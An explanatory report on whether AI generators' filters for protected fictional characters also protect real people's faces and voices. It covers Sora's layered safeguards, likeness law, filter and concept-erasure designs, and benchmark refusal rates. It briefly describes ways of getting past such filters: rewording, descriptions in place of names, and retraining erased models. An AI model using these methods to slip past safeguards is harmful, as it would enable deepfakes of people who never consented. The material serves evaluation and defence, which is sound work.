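# Do AI generators' safeguards for protected characters also protect real people?

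## What do image, video and voice generators protect, and where do the filters sit?

Image, video and voice generators are AI systems that turn a written request into a picture, a clip or speech. Many also accept a reference, meaning a photograph, video or recording that the user uploads as a model to follow. Developers train these systems on very large collections of images and sound, much of it from the public web, so the systems can reproduce many things that belong to somebody, such as Pikachu, Darth Vader, a living actor's face or a broadcaster's voice. Companies that sell access to generators therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a generator from producing a class of content. They often write a separate rule for each class and sometimes build a separate filter for it, so a filter for one class may or may not block content in another.

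Disputes over generators repeatedly involve four classes of content. The first is protected characters, meaning fictional characters whose appearance someone owns under copyright or trademark law. When ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, people used it to make clips of Spider-Man and Mario, as Information Age (2026) reported. The second class is real faces, as in a Seedance clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fist fight. The third is real voices. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the case of Stephen Fry, the British actor and presenter, whose voice someone recreated with AI to narrate a documentary without his permission. Face and voice are the main parts of a person's likeness, the features by which others recognise them.

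The fourth class is false scenes of a person committing a crime. For example, a generator could produce a video of a town councillor accepting an envelope of cash from a builder. Showing the councillor's face may be lawful, but the harm comes from what the councillor appears to do. The same government report lists false accusation of a crime among the harms of digital replicas, the usual legal term for AI imitations of someone's appearance or voice.

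### One request and five places to stop it

OpenAI ran a video generator, Sora, from December 2024 until April 2026. It described Sora's safeguards in two system cards, which are documents that set out a model's risks, tests and protections. The *Sora System Card* (2024) covers the first model, and the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers its successor, which added sound.

A user might upload a photograph of a famous living actor and ask for a clip in which the actor robs a bank with Darth Vader and speaks a line. That request would involve all four classes.

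Account and consent rules apply first, and they depend more on who the user is than on what the prompt says. OpenAI admitted only adults to the first Sora and let only some of them upload pictures of people. When it launched Sora 2, it aimed to block all real people except users who had opted in through cameo, a feature that let them control the use of their own likeness. By March 2026, users could also animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). That document describes no check on whether the attestation is true. The actor in the example has not opted in, so the rule should block the video, but this depends on the later stages detecting that the person in it is a particular real person.

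The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the user's words before the system generates anything. For Sora, OpenAI used blocklists of forbidden text, a moderation classifier (a model trained to sort content into permitted and forbidden classes), and a version of its GPT language model adapted to judge a few harder topics. These included deceptive content and "third-party content", which OpenAI doesn't define but which presumably includes characters like Darth Vader. Video takes some seconds to generate, and OpenAI used that time to run the slower checks without making the user wait.

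In a further step, a language model rewrote requests instead of refusing them. It removed the names of public figures, gave the people in the scene specific attributes and described branded objects in generic terms. The bank robbery video might then show an unnamed grey-haired man instead of the actor. The user gets a video without any refusal, which makes it harder to judge a safeguard by counting refusals.

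The photograph goes through the reference check, which examines the images, video or audio that a user uploads. OpenAI's language-model filter checked the upload and the text together in a single call to catch harmful combinations of parts that look harmless alone. OpenAI's red teamers, outsiders asked to attack the system before release, made more than 15,000 generations with the first Sora between September and December 2024 and exposed the risk that users would turn innocent uploads into deepfakes or into sexual or violent material. Sora 2 launched with restrictions on all video uploads and on any image upload containing a photorealistic person. These restrictions are blunt, but they apply without identifying the person, so they cover a town councillor as well as a film star.

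Developers can also build protection into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model can depict. They can leave material out of the training data, or use concept erasure, which changes the weights after training so that the generator can no longer depict a chosen person, character or thing. Before training, OpenAI removed the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive material, including some hate symbols. Neither card mentions concept erasure or the removal of characters or faces from the training data. Sora could therefore probably draw both Darth Vader and the actor, and their protection depended on the layers around the model.

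The last filter is the output classifier, a model that inspects the finished image, video or sound and blocks it if it matches a forbidden class. The first Sora had specialised classifiers for nudity, minors, violence and possible misuse of likeness. They checked sampled frames, two per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. For Sora 2, OpenAI added what it calls a reasoning monitor, a model trained to apply the company's written content policies to finished videos. Sora 2's safeguards also scanned transcripts of the audio, which record the words but not the sound of the voice.

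OpenAI's own figures give little support for the idea that five layers, each with a small failure rate, together make blocking nearly certain. In its tests of nudity and suggestive content on the first Sora, with roughly 200 forbidden samples per category, the input checks stopped 97.25%, and the full system, including output checks, stopped 97.59%. On samples of that size, the difference is a case or two. Requests that get past one layer may well get past the next, since the same oddity can cause both to fail.

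### Who owns a character, and who owns a face

Copyright covers the artistic work behind a character such as Darth Vader, and trademark law can cover the character's name and image as signs of who is selling the goods. The owner is usually a large company with lawyers, and it can act fast. Disney and Paramount reportedly sent ByteDance demands to stop within days of the Seedance 2.0 release. Owners can also license their characters, as Disney did in December 2025 when it licensed more than 200 to OpenAI for use in Sora, according to the same Information Age article. Identifiable people whom the videos imitate generally have weaker tools. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that she was less concerned about the commercial harm to such companies than about the personal and emotional harm to these people.

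Copyright does little to protect real people, because it covers a photograph, film or recording but not the identity of the person in it. The UK government explains that, under British law, the first owner of copyright is the photographer for a photograph, the producer and principal director for a film, and the producer for a sound recording. Copyright doesn't cover a singer's vocal character. An AI replica that copies no substantial part of an existing work will not itself infringe copyright, however exact the resemblance. People who want to object must use other branches of law, each of which deals with a different wrong. Publicity rights, where they exist, give a person control over commercial use of their identity, and would suit a fake endorsement. Privacy and data protection law concern the use of someone's image or personal information. Defamation law concerns false statements that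 damage a reputation, and best fits the bank robbery.

Countries differ widely in how much of this they offer. According to *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a bill briefing by the British member of parliament Chi Onwurah, France treats a person's right over their own image as part of the right to privacy, and its criminal code covers pictures published without consent as well as AI deepfakes. In the United States, publicity rights come mainly from the individual states. The American actors' union was campaigning in June for a federal bill against unauthorised replicas, the NO FAKES Act (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*), and in November the bill's supporters were still pressing Congress to pass it. The United Kingdom has no general image right. People there rely on data protection law, online safety rules, particular criminal offences, defamation,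 trade marks, and passing off, a claim against someone who trades on another's reputation. Passing off requires business goodwill or a reputation to trade on, which a film star may have but the councillor almost certainly does not.

On 30 November 2026, British actors pressed the government to close this gap. According to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026), Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and some 5,000 other members of the performers' union Equity signed an open letter asking the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. These rights would cover the public and politicians as well as performers. The letter's claim that "currently, there are no protections in place" is overstated, because making or sharing fake intimate images without permission is already a crime in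 the UK, and the patchwork of existing law covers some other replicas. John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, said more narrowly in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas and that only a new law would change this.

That new law was not yet in place when the actors wrote. In March 2026, a House of Lords committee recommended statutory protection against unauthorised replicas, according to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026). In May, SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) reported that the government planned a consultation for the summer. At the end of November, the government was still promising to begin one by the end of the year.

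The legal difference also makes filters harder to build for people than for characters. A classifier can in principle detect Darth Vader from the picture alone, but the picture doesn't show whether a real man agreed to appear in it, or whether he really did what it depicts, such as robbing a bank. OpenAI concedes in the Sora 2 card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". A licence between two companies can make a forbidden character permissible overnight, but a filter can apply that change to every user alike. Consent is harder to apply because it varies by person and by use, and people can withdraw it.

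### Transfer, substitution and three ways of counting

Transfer means that a safeguard built for one category also protects another. For example, protection has transferred if a company's filter for Disney characters also stops clips of real actors, but not if the company protects actors with a separate filter. The two cases can look identical from outside, so transfer is hard to prove for a commercial system whose owner does not publish its design.

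The first Sora card describes a filter for real children that also caught fictional ones. OpenAI built a classifier to detect realistic children and wanted it to ignore cartoon and other fictitious children. In a test on 1,050 images of fictitious children, it flagged 323 as real, nearly a third. OpenAI rightly counted these as errors, since its policy allowed such images. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and broadening a filter risks more of it. The result suggests that a visual classifier can carry over from people to drawings when the two share visible features, as real and drawn children do, though a masked villain and a living actor have much less in common.

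Substitution means asking for the same content in a different way, such as by using a description instead of a name, a misspelling, or an altered picture. Sora's red teamers learned over many attempts which words triggered the safeguards, then tried other phrasing. Substitution and transfer need separate tests, because a safeguard could in theory transfer well to new categories but fail under substitution, or block every rewording of "Darth Vader" but protect no one else.

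Researchers score such tests with three easily confused rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests the system declines. The occurrence rate is the share of requests whose output shows the protected person or character. The attack success rate covers only requests designed to evade the safeguards, and is the share of those that pass the filters and yield the forbidden content.

A hypothetical example shows how much these rates can differ for the same generator and character. A tester sends the generator 100 plain requests that name a protected character. It declines 20 and produces 80 videos, but a rewriting step has removed the name from most of the prompts, so the character appears in only 8 videos. The refusal rate is 20% and the occurrence rate is 8%. The refusal rate alone would make the safeguard look weak, even though the character seldom appears. The tester then sends 50 requests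 that use substitution. The generator declines 5, and 30 of the remaining 45 videos show the character, for an attack success rate of 60%. Comparing characters with celebrities therefore means little unless the tester uses the same rate and the same kind of request for both.

OpenAI published none of the three for protected characters, for real voices or for the plain use of a real face. Its scores for Sora 2 cover sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. They address likeness only within sexual content, where the safeguards blocked 98.40% of unsafe videos that used someone's likeness and 96.04% of those that did not. The closest score to one for fabricated crimes is in the first card, where a filter for deceptive election content, a category that includes depictions of fraudulent or otherwise illegal activity, caught 98.23% of the forbidden cases in a test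 built from about 500 synthetic prompts.

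## Could a filter built for characters recognise a real person?

Every filter compares the user's words with a list, a picture with stored examples, or a finished video with a written rule. What it compares determines what it can recognise, so one can roughly predict, before running any test, how a filter built for Pikachu would handle Tom Cruise. Most designs would do nothing, with some odd exceptions.

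### How each kind of filter decides

The simplest filter blocks any prompt that contains a name on a list. Adding Pikachu to the list does not protect Tom Cruise, who would need his own entry, but a list of characters can catch real people by accident. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes 198 entries for cartoon characters, among them Anna, Alice, Archie and Edgar. A filter that matches single words against those entries would protect the actress Anna Kendrick only through over-refusal, since it would also block a request for a birthday card for somebody's niece Anna.

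A more flexible filter compares meanings. It relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word, a sentence or a picture so that similar things get similar numbers. Many filters for image generators use CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP puts text and images in the same space, so a photograph of a banana lands near the word "banana". To compare two embeddings *u* and *v*, a filter usually computes their cosine similarity:

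$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The developer stores the embeddings of forbidden things and sets a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it.

Such a filter can also block concepts close to the stored items, so its effect on real people depends on what lies near a character. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, searched a dictionary for the 100 words closest to each of their test concepts in CLIP's embedding space. For Pikachu, they singled out Mickey, the minions, Stitch, the Easter bunny, an ordinary bunny, bananas, lemons and yellow birds. A dictionary lists few film stars, so the search can't show exactly how far away they are. Still, as its threshold is loosened, a Pikachu filter should start blocking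 other cartoon characters and yellow fruit well before it blocks a film star such as Tom Cruise.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of pictures labelled as forbidden or allowed. Training adjusts its weights until it separates the two groups, and it then classifies new pictures by the features that separated them. Those features depend on the allowed examples as much as the forbidden ones. If a developer trains a character classifier with Disney stills as the forbidden group and ordinary photographs as the allowed group, the classifier learns to treat a photographed human face as a sign that the picture is harmless.

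A classifier can accidentally flag things that look like what it was built to detect, as OpenAI's classifier for realistic children did with fictitious ones. Characters and real people look most alike in live-action film. Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of the *Hunger Games* films, has Jennifer Lawrence's face, so a classifier trained on stills of the character would probably flag photographs of the actress. A classifier trained on images of Pikachu or the masked Darth Vader would have no human face to learn from.

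Some newer filters use a language or vision model to check whether a prompt or picture breaks a written policy. They can catch anything that the policy covers and the model can recognise. A company can easily extend the policy by adding a sentence about real people, which the same model can enforce. The protection would then come from that sentence, and the rule about characters would have contributed only the software. The model may recognise Tom Cruise's face from its training data, but the filter would still miss people whose faces probably weren't in that data, such as a town councillor.

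Face-matching software computes an embedding of each human face in a picture and compares it with the embeddings of people on a register. It can work only for people who have supplied a photograph, whether or not they are famous. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which researchers often use to score their experiments, has a similar limit. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) describes it as a classifier that recognises 2,300 celebrities, so it cannot identify anyone else. Neither kind of system is much use for detecting a cartoon mouse. Film roles are again the exception, because a register that includes Jennifer Lawrence also covers most pictures of Katniss Everdeen.

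### Filters for nudity and violence, tested on characters and politicians

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these designs on the same prompts. Their benchmark contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of risky content, including cartoon characters and political figures. They collected pictures of 143 Disney and 60 Pokémon characters and had GPT-4 write roughly a thousand prompts from them. The political prompts involve people like Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden, so the test covers only very famous people.

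The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, which made two images for each prompt. The occurrence rate is the share of prompts for which the detector, a small vision-language model, found the character or politician in at least one of the two images.

| Filter added to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | What it checks | What it was for | Cartoon characters still produced | Political figures still produced |
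|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | All 14 categories, with separate entries for each | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| NSFW text filter | Prompt | Sexual and other unsafe text | 58.8% | 30.7% |
| NSFW image filter | Image | Pornographic images | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Q16 | Image | Violent, disturbing and otherwise inappropriate images | 79.0% | 75.7% |
| All four together | Both | – | 3.0% | 17.7% |

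The other rows mean little unless compared with the unfiltered one. The NSFW ("not safe for work") image filter let through more than 80% of the cartoons and 90% of the politicians. Both rates are within half a point of the generator's rates with no filter, so the filter had almost no effect on either category. Its developers trained it to detect pornography, and images of a clothed president or a Disney princess have none of the relevant features.

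Q16 classifies a finished image by comparing its CLIP embedding with learned embeddings for risky and harmless content and choosing the closer match. It removed about 4% of the successful cartoon prompts and 17% of the successful political ones. The gap may have little to do with the people themselves, because some of the political images are distorted or mocking portraits, and Q16's developers built it to react to disturbing pictures.

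The paper's supplement reports a smaller experiment, with 50 prompts per category, in a table whose column headings are probably in the wrong order. As printed, the table shows Q16 letting through only 10% of the cartoons but 82% of the politicians. If the columns follow the order in the paper's own chart of the experiment, the cartoon figure is 74%, close to the 79% in the main test, and the 10% belongs to a category of disturbing images, which Q16 ought to be good at blocking.

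The NSFW text filter removed two thirds of the successful political prompts and 29% of the successful cartoon prompts, though nobody had designed it for copyright. This may not show that a filter for unsafe text also protects real people, because the same filter removed about 15% of the successful prompts for company logos such as Toyota's, which don't seem unsafe. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it blocks harmless prompts, so some of these removals may be over-refusal. With the politicians, the filter may also have reacted to the conflict and satire in the prompts more than to the names.

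The keyword list did best in both categories, but the researchers built it from the names of characters and politicians in the test prompts themselves. The result for politicians is still puzzling, because the supplement reports that the list matches 99.8% of the political-figure prompts, which is inconsistent with 17.8% of them getting through. The two figures presumably come from different versions of the list or of the prompts. Either way, the list covers both categories because the researchers compiled 198 entries for characters and another 202 for political figures. The character entries alone would have protected hardly any politicians.

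None of the filters in the table was for characters alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a character filter would also block politicians. It shows that image filters for nudity and violence give characters and politicians little protection. Without filters, seven other open models in the benchmark produced the characters for 82% to 94% of the prompts and the politicians for 83% to 97%, so even the newer ones needed filters.

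The supplement's results are more encouraging for filters that read a policy. Zhang and colleagues gave six vision-language models the benchmark's short definition of each category and had them judge images. All six flagged about 96% or more of the politicians, but the share of cartoon characters they flagged ranged from 0.4% to 90.9%. Three of the six were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The 3-billion-parameter version flagged 52.4% of the characters, the 7-billion version 0.4%, and the 32-billion version 90.9%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

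The wording of the definitions may explain some of the difference between the results for politicians and characters. The definition for politicians covers any image of a political leader or public official, which a model can judge from the picture alone. The one for characters covers their "unauthorized" use, but a picture doesn't show whether its maker had a licence. When the researchers replaced the general definition with a description of the specific thing to look for, such as a named character, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on characters rose from 0.4% to 74.4%, so it could evidently already recognise most of them. A company that forbids pictures of real people "without consent" would run into the same difficulty. However, the scores don't account for false alarms, so a model that flagged every image would have scored 100%.

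### Removing a character from the model

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, so what it affects depends on how the model stores what it has learned. Most of the research uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the embedding of the prompt steers the prediction. To erase Snoopy, a developer tries to change how the name affects these predictions while leaving everything else unchanged.

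Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, was an influential early method from 2023. It uses the model's own knowledge of a concept against it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train with an objective of the same family, which in simplified form has two parts:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_0(z,\varnothing)-\lambda\,[\,\epsilon_0(z,c)-\epsilon_0(z,\varnothing)\,]$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon^{*}\rVert^2$$

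Here *z* is a noisy image, *c* is the concept to erase and ∅ is an empty prompt. The original model, ε₀, makes one prediction with the concept and one without it. The difference, in square brackets, is what the concept contributes to the picture. The first line subtracts that contribution, scaled by a strength λ, from the prediction for the empty prompt to get a target that points away from the concept. The second line measures how far the new model's prediction, ε_θ, is from the target when the model receives the concept's name, and training reduces that distance. After training, the name "Snoopy" steers the picture away from Snoopy. No other character or person appears in the loss, so any effect on them comes from weights that several concepts share.

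Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, followed in 2024. It skips the training and solves for the new weights directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, write its objective like this:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert (W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta C_0\rVert^2$$

*W* is a matrix that turns text embeddings into signals for the picture, and Δ is the change to it. *C*₁ holds the embeddings of the concepts to erase, and *C*\* holds those of their replacements, for example "dog" for "Snoopy". The first term is small when the erased name produces the same signals as its replacement. *C*₀ holds the concepts to keep, and the second term penalises any edit that alters them.

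One can also work out what the edit would do to other concepts if nobody protected them. *SPEED* gives the solution with the second term removed and a small penalty on the size of Δ in its place. For a single erased concept *c*₁ with replacement *c*\*, it reduces to a simple expression for the change in the signals of any other concept *c*₀:

$$\Delta c_0=\frac{c_1\cdot c_0}{1+\lVert c_1\rVert^2}\;W(c_*-c_1)$$

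The fraction depends on how much the two embeddings overlap. A name whose embedding overlaps heavily with that of "Snoopy" changes a lot, and a name with no overlap doesn't change at all. The second factor is the same for every concept and points from Snoopy towards "dog". So if the edit did reach a politician, it would push the picture in that direction rather than specifically remove the features that make the politician recognisable. The later parts of the network are not linear, so the finished picture may not change in the same proportion. But the expression still gives a definite reason to expect erasure to spread to similar characters first and to do little to protect real people.

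The *SPEED* method does more than UCE to prevent spread. It calculates this shift for each concept on a list of things to keep, selects those the edit would disturb most, and allows only weight changes that leave those concepts approximately unchanged. If a developer put real people on that list while erasing characters, the method would by design prevent the erasure from transferring to them.

### Spread counts as a fault

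Researchers on erasure try hard to make it narrow. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) named "locality" as one of two properties that reliable erasure needs, meaning that the model can still generate everything else. Experiments also test for this. *MACE* (2024), the best-known early attempt to erase many people at once, removed up to 100 celebrities and checked the results against another 100 who were meant to be kept. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) erased 30 celebrities and kept 100. If erasing one celebrity had also protected those meant to be kept, that would have counted as damage in both experiments.

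Erasure methods still can't remove one concept without affecting others. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) give the example of erasing Barack Obama, which can also weaken the model's concept of a man or a person and spoil its pictures of Will Smith. They say that preserving such close peers "remains unsolved". For someone who wants broad protection, this spillover is a small reason for hope.

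Erasing a character also affects other things, mostly those that look like it. Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then generated ten images of each of several other subjects. The original model drew a recognisable Mickey in nine of ten images, compared with three after erasure with ESD and none with *Receler*'s method. Bananas fell from eight in ten to two with ESD and one with *Receler*'s method, and some of the remaining bananas were the wrong colour. The edits had evidently removed some general yellowness along with Pikachu. With ten images per subject the numbers are rough, but the pattern matches what the overlap of embeddings predicts.

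In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) come closest to testing whether erasing a character affects a model's pictures of people. They erased Snoopy and measured how much the model's pictures of other things changed, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images statistically and is zero when they match. With MACE, an older method, the distance was 118 for Mickey, 82 for Pikachu, 66 for "legislator" and 43 for dogs, so erasing the cartoon dog changed pictures of legislators more than pictures of dogs. With their own method, CARE, all four distances fell to between 2 and 6.

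That side effect changes images of people, but it hardly protects anyone. "Legislator" is an occupation, and a picture of a legislator can change a great deal without anyone's face becoming harder to recognise. Neither the paper nor the benchmark it borrows from includes a test of whether erasing a character also erases a particular real person. The progress from the older method to CARE also suggests that the side effect is shrinking as the field improves.

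Erasing one celebrity from a model has a modest effect on its images of similar people. In tests with 50 celebrities, Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to pick the people most similar to each erased celebrity. The unedited model produced these similar people correctly in 82.2% of images. After erasure with ESD, the share fell to 68.6%, while with MACE it rose to 89.5%, for unclear reasons. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found even smaller effects on other concepts for every method but one, though it tested only simple cases. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) concludes the opposite, that current techniques fail to preserve the quality of what remains. The results depend heavily on how similar the tested concepts are to the erased one.

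There is better evidence that erasure can spread among characters. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to erase cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, giving each method the same 50 keywords, and then ran their cartoon prompts. The most common characters each account for only about 1% of those prompts, so if every keyword was a character's name, the keywords covered at most half of the prompts. Without any spread, the occurrence rate should then have stayed above about 41%, half of the original 82.6%. It fell to 28.1% with MACE and to 15.7% with a newer method called TRCE.

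MACE's overall quality fell in the process, and its pictures for ordinary prompts matched the text much less well. TRCE's pictures were hardly affected, so it seems to have suppressed many characters that nobody had listed without badly damaging the model. The calculation depends on an assumption about the keywords. Other methods did far worse. SPEED left the rate at 85.4%, no lower than before, so it apparently failed even on the names it was given. The researchers also erased political figures from the same generator, but in a separate run with separate keywords. They don't report whether erasing cartoon characters made the model any worse at drawing politicians.

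Removing a general term such as "cartoon character" or "celebrity" from a model may not remove the particular characters or people it covers. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models still drew laptops after the word "electronic" was erased. Similarly, a generator without the word "celebrity" could probably still draw Tom Cruise.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods that learn from pictures as well as words can also suppress unrelated things that share the target's shape or pose. Suppressing a human-looking character might therefore affect real people who resemble it, and the resemblance is strongest for actors who played the character on film. *RealEra* (2024) tests this link in the opposite direction, checking whether a model from which an actor has supposedly been removed still generates the actor when someone asks for one of their famous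 roles.

Erasure can fail even on its intended target when a prompt describes the target without naming it. Wei and colleagues tested erased concepts with their names, with synonyms where these exist, and with descriptions that avoid the name. For everyday objects, the erasure method MACE succeeded 98.6% of the time against the plain name but 70.5% against long descriptions. For celebrities, its scores stayed above 97% even with descriptions, but the unedited model also failed to produce the right person from a description more than 90% of the time. The high scores on descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the erasure worked. A stronger generator might be better at drawing people from descriptions.

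Erased concepts can also return when somebody trains the model further. Li and colleagues, in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a dog. With ESD, one of those methods, the success rate for gun prompts rose from 2% to 24%. With their own method, it was 6% after fine-tuning. They also tested nudity and Van Gogh's style, but not characters or real people. This weakness matters most for models that anyone can download and alter, because a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide what further training they receive.

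### One safeguard or two?

If a commercial generator refuses to draw both Darth Vader and Tom Cruise, the company may have written two lists, trained two classifiers, or written separate policy paragraphs on copyright and likeness. In each case, the company had to add the protection for actors separately, and that protection would remain even if the company removed the character filter.

The results of the erasure experiments are easy to mistake for evidence of transfer. Moon and colleagues report that UCE reduced the occurrence of celebrities from 62.8% to 0.1% and that of characters and other intellectual property from 68.3% to 3.4%. The benchmark treats each celebrity and each character as a separate target and averages the results. The similar reductions show that the same technique works on both categories, but not whether erasing Mickey Mouse also protects a film star.

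A generator can also seem to protect someone it can't draw. Stable Diffusion 1.4's failure to produce celebrities from descriptions is one example. This is even more likely with private people, because a model that was trained on few pictures of the councillor can't produce a good likeness from the name alone. It can once a user uploads a photograph, so a tester who never uploads one could easily mistake the model's inability to draw someone for a safeguard.

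Such tests are therefore better at showing that a character filter misses real people than that it catches them. If a product blocks Darth Vader but draws Tom Cruise, its character filter almost certainly doesn't cover him. If it blocks both, the character filter may have caught Cruise too, but two separate filters or one deliberately broad rule would explain the result about equally well. A tester would have to switch off one filter at a time to tell these explanations apart.

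The councillor is a better test than the film star, because no company is likely to have put a councillor's name on a list. But a refusal still wouldn't show that the character filter was responsible, since a blanket rule like Sora 2's early restriction on uploaded pictures of people would stop the request even if OpenAI didn't block any characters.

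## Do models that refuse characters also refuse celebrities?

Several models refuse both characters and celebrities when the prompt contains a name, but most of them refuse descriptions of superheroes more often than descriptions of film stars. The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), which tested fourteen image generators in March 2026 with prompts for characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns film and game characters.

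Eleven of the generators were commercial: Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas, Runway's Gen-4 Image, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 3, Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, and three from Stability AI. The researchers tested these as customers receive them, with any filters the companies had added. The other three, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma, have open weights, and the researchers ran them on their own machines without filters. These three refused nothing, and they are a useful control because if they fail to draw somebody, a prompt filter or output classifier can't be the reason.

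The test covers 201 people, characters and logos: 46 celebrities, 38 comic-book superheroes and villains, 43 other comic, cartoon and manga characters, 35 video game characters and 39 logos. The celebrities include Julia Roberts, Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the South Korean actor Park Bo-gum. Within each category, the researchers balanced Western names with East and Southeast Asian ones, and more mainstream names with less mainstream ones. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to generate the lists, which people then checked. Even the "less mainstream" celebrities are therefore famous enough for a small model to name, and all are better known than a town councillor.

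Each entry has nine prompts. Three contain the name and a label such as "Actor" or "DC Comics", and two of those three also describe the person or character's appearance. The other six omit the name and use keywords or a description of about 30 or 60 words. A model that blocked every name and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 33%. The labels may also bias the comparison between categories. A superhero's label is the publisher, which could trigger a filter that looks for corporate owners, while an actor's label is only the occupation. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have raised refusals overall.

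The researchers counted a refusal when the company's system returned an error code for filtered content. The code doesn't show which filter acted or why, so a violence filter may have blocked some superheroes, though the researchers checked the prompts and think this unlikely. To score the pictures, they asked Qwen3-VL-30B, an open vision-language model, whether each one showed any recognisable character, real person or logo. They didn't give it the prompt or the intended name, so a picture of the wrong actor would still count towards the occurrence rate. The model was right only 68% of the time on a separate set of labelled pictures, and it tended to report protected content where there was none, so small differences in occurrence mean little.

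### Names, descriptions and the order of the models

Overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% for each of Stability AI's models to 50% for Titan Image G2. Nova Canvas refused 37% of prompts and Gen-4 Image 31%, and no other model refused more than 16%. Titan, Nova and Gen-4 refused about 80% of prompts that contained a name, and most of the ones they accepted were for logos. They therefore refused nearly every named celebrity and character. Amazon and Runway must have deliberately included real people in their safeguards.

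The same three models refused only 1% to 2% of all logo prompts. In law, a logo is closer to a character like Darth Vader than to a celebrity like Tom Cruise, yet these models treated celebrities like characters and left logos almost unprotected. This suggests that the protection did not spread from characters to celebrities by itself.

The models differ much more on descriptions without names. The table shows the results for the 60-word descriptions, 92 of celebrities and 76 of superheroes and villains.

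| Model | Superheroes refused | Cartoon characters refused | Game characters refused | Logos refused | Celebrities refused | Pictures with a recognisable likeness, celebrity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | 66% | 55% | 48% | 4% | 39% | 5% |
| Nova Canvas | 40% | 23% | 29% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT Image 1 | 37% | 13% | 9% | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| DALL·E 3 | 22% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
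| Gen-4 Image | 18% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 34% | 8% |
| Imagen 3 | 8% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Imagen 4 | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Stability AI's three models | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 7–10% |
| Three open models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3–12% |

The models' refusal rankings differ between superheroes and celebrities. Nova Canvas falls from second for superheroes to sixth for celebrities, where it refused only one of 92 descriptions, while Nano Banana rises from sixth to second. Nano Banana's figure is less certain because Google's system returned no specific code for filtered content from this model. The researchers instead counted a general "unknown" error, after checking by hand that it appeared for prompts that other models had blocked, but some of those errors may have had other causes. Nano Banana also refused only 4% of celebrity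 prompts when they were lists of keywords.

Amazon's Nova may have refused 40% of the superhero descriptions but 1% of the celebrity descriptions because it rarely draws a recognisable celebrity. Only 2% of its pictures for the celebrity descriptions contained a recognisable likeness, and an output classifier for celebrity faces would have nothing to detect in a picture of a stranger. Superheroes are easier to produce from a description. FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma, which have no filters, drew something recognisable for 59% and 58% of the superhero descriptions. A filter that checks the picture would therefore refuse many more superheroes than celebrities even if it recognised both equally well.

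That explanation is less convincing for Imagen 4, which refused none of the long celebrity descriptions and produced a recognisable likeness for 20% of them, the highest share of any model. Hoag and colleagues note that Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities on both the prompt and the image. If those safeguards were active in this test, they seldom led to a refusal and missed many of the likenesses that the judge recognised.

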